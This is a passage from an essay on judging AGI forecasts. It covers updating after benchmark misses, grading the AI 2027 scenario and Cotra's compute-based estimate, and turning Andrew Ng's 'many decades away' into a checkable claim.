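An expert who was too slow about benchmarks should probably bring her AGI date forward, but how far depends on why she set it so late. Suppose she put AGI 20 years away, allowing five years for AI to master the kinds of task that benchmarks contain and 15 for everything else, such as working reliably for months or handling physical objects. If only the first part goes twice as fast, AGI comes two and a half years sooner. If whatever sped up the first part doubles the speed of the rest too, AGI comes ten years sooner. The benchmark scores can't show which is right, so the forecaster should ask her which she believes.

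Forecasters who were wrong about AI's benchmark results have also been right about its wider effects. Todd agreed with most of them that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he says that it hasn't. A benchmark has fixed questions and a marking scheme, whereas the panel's definition of AGI requires outperforming professionals across whole occupations. A company could build a system that gets the top score on every benchmark but still can't run an accounts department.

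Smaller misses on a few questions are weak grounds for trusting one group over another. In the tournament, the AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results. Multiplying each group's probabilities, as if the results were independent, gives the AI experts a figure about 65 times as high. But the results weren't independent, and over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The groups also disagreed about whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, and the outcome alone won't prove either figure right.

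Alexander warns about people who treat a forecast's unreliability as a reason to move it in the direction they already favoured. The recent misses are a reason to move AGI dates earlier, but they don't justify moving them to next year. Researchers can also predict dates that are too early, as the 2016 panel did for the six milestones that Alexander counted as late.

### Long-range forecasts and vague ones

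Long-range forecasts are even harder to check in retrospect, because so many can't be scored. Of the 257 AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined, 162 (63%) had no timeline.

When a forecaster publishes the assumptions behind a date, other people can check some of them before the date arrives. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparison with the human brain, then how fast the supply was growing, and calculated when there would be enough. Her median was 2052. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her assumptions have held up remarkably well, including the idea that progress would come from more computing power, yet a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The date hasn't been proved wrong, since AGI hasn't arrived on any agreed definition, but people can already check the growth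 rate she used, only because she published it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes both numerical and descriptive predictions, which allows a small comparison of the two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. That may be true, but descriptions are easier to grade leniently. For example, the scenario had programming agents taking instructions through office chat services such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo saw little of this but still thought the prediction was correct in spirit. An outside grader might have been stricter.

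The numbers also needed judgement. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the pace from about 65% to 75% or 84%, depending on the average. A pace does at least convert into a date. The scenario had AI going from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. The start of that year was 21 months after publication and the end was 33, so at 65% of the pace the two come after

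21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

which is late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then push both dates back by up to a year, because they expect the growth in computing power and staff to slow. Nobody could do this with "AI will advance quickly".

### Rewriting a remark so that it can be checked

Andrew Ng's "many decades away" can be made checkable without a probability. The right-hand column shows one proposed way to do this, and Ng hasn't agreed to any of it.

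| Part | What he said | A version that somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | The same, in the opinion of most members of a named panel |
| Date | "Many decades" | Not before the end of 2056 |
| Likelihood | Not stated | "I would be surprised" |
| What would count against it | Not stated | By the end of 2030, one AI system learns to drive a truck from no more lessons than a trainee driver gets, and also writes a PhD thesis that examiners pass |

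Each row involves a choice that Ng might reject. The 2056 date, for example, assumes that "many" means at least three, and he may have meant five. The forecaster should send him the whole table and let him change it, because a failed claim can't count against him if he never accepted it.

The last row matters most, since few people will wait until 2056 to check the others. It uses Ng's own two examples of what AGI could do. The thesis would be a poor indicator by itself, because after the mathematical results of autumn 2026 people on both sides might expect AI to produce one soon. The truck example is better, provided that Ng would be surprised to see it happen by 2030. If he says it wouldn't change his mind, the forecaster can ask what would, as Yudkowsky did when he asked his panel for the least impressive thing AI couldn't do.

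Ng has said he would think again if both things happen by 2030, though that wouldn't refute his remark. If neither happens, the remark gains only a little support, because many people who expect AGI in the 2040s would have predicted the same.
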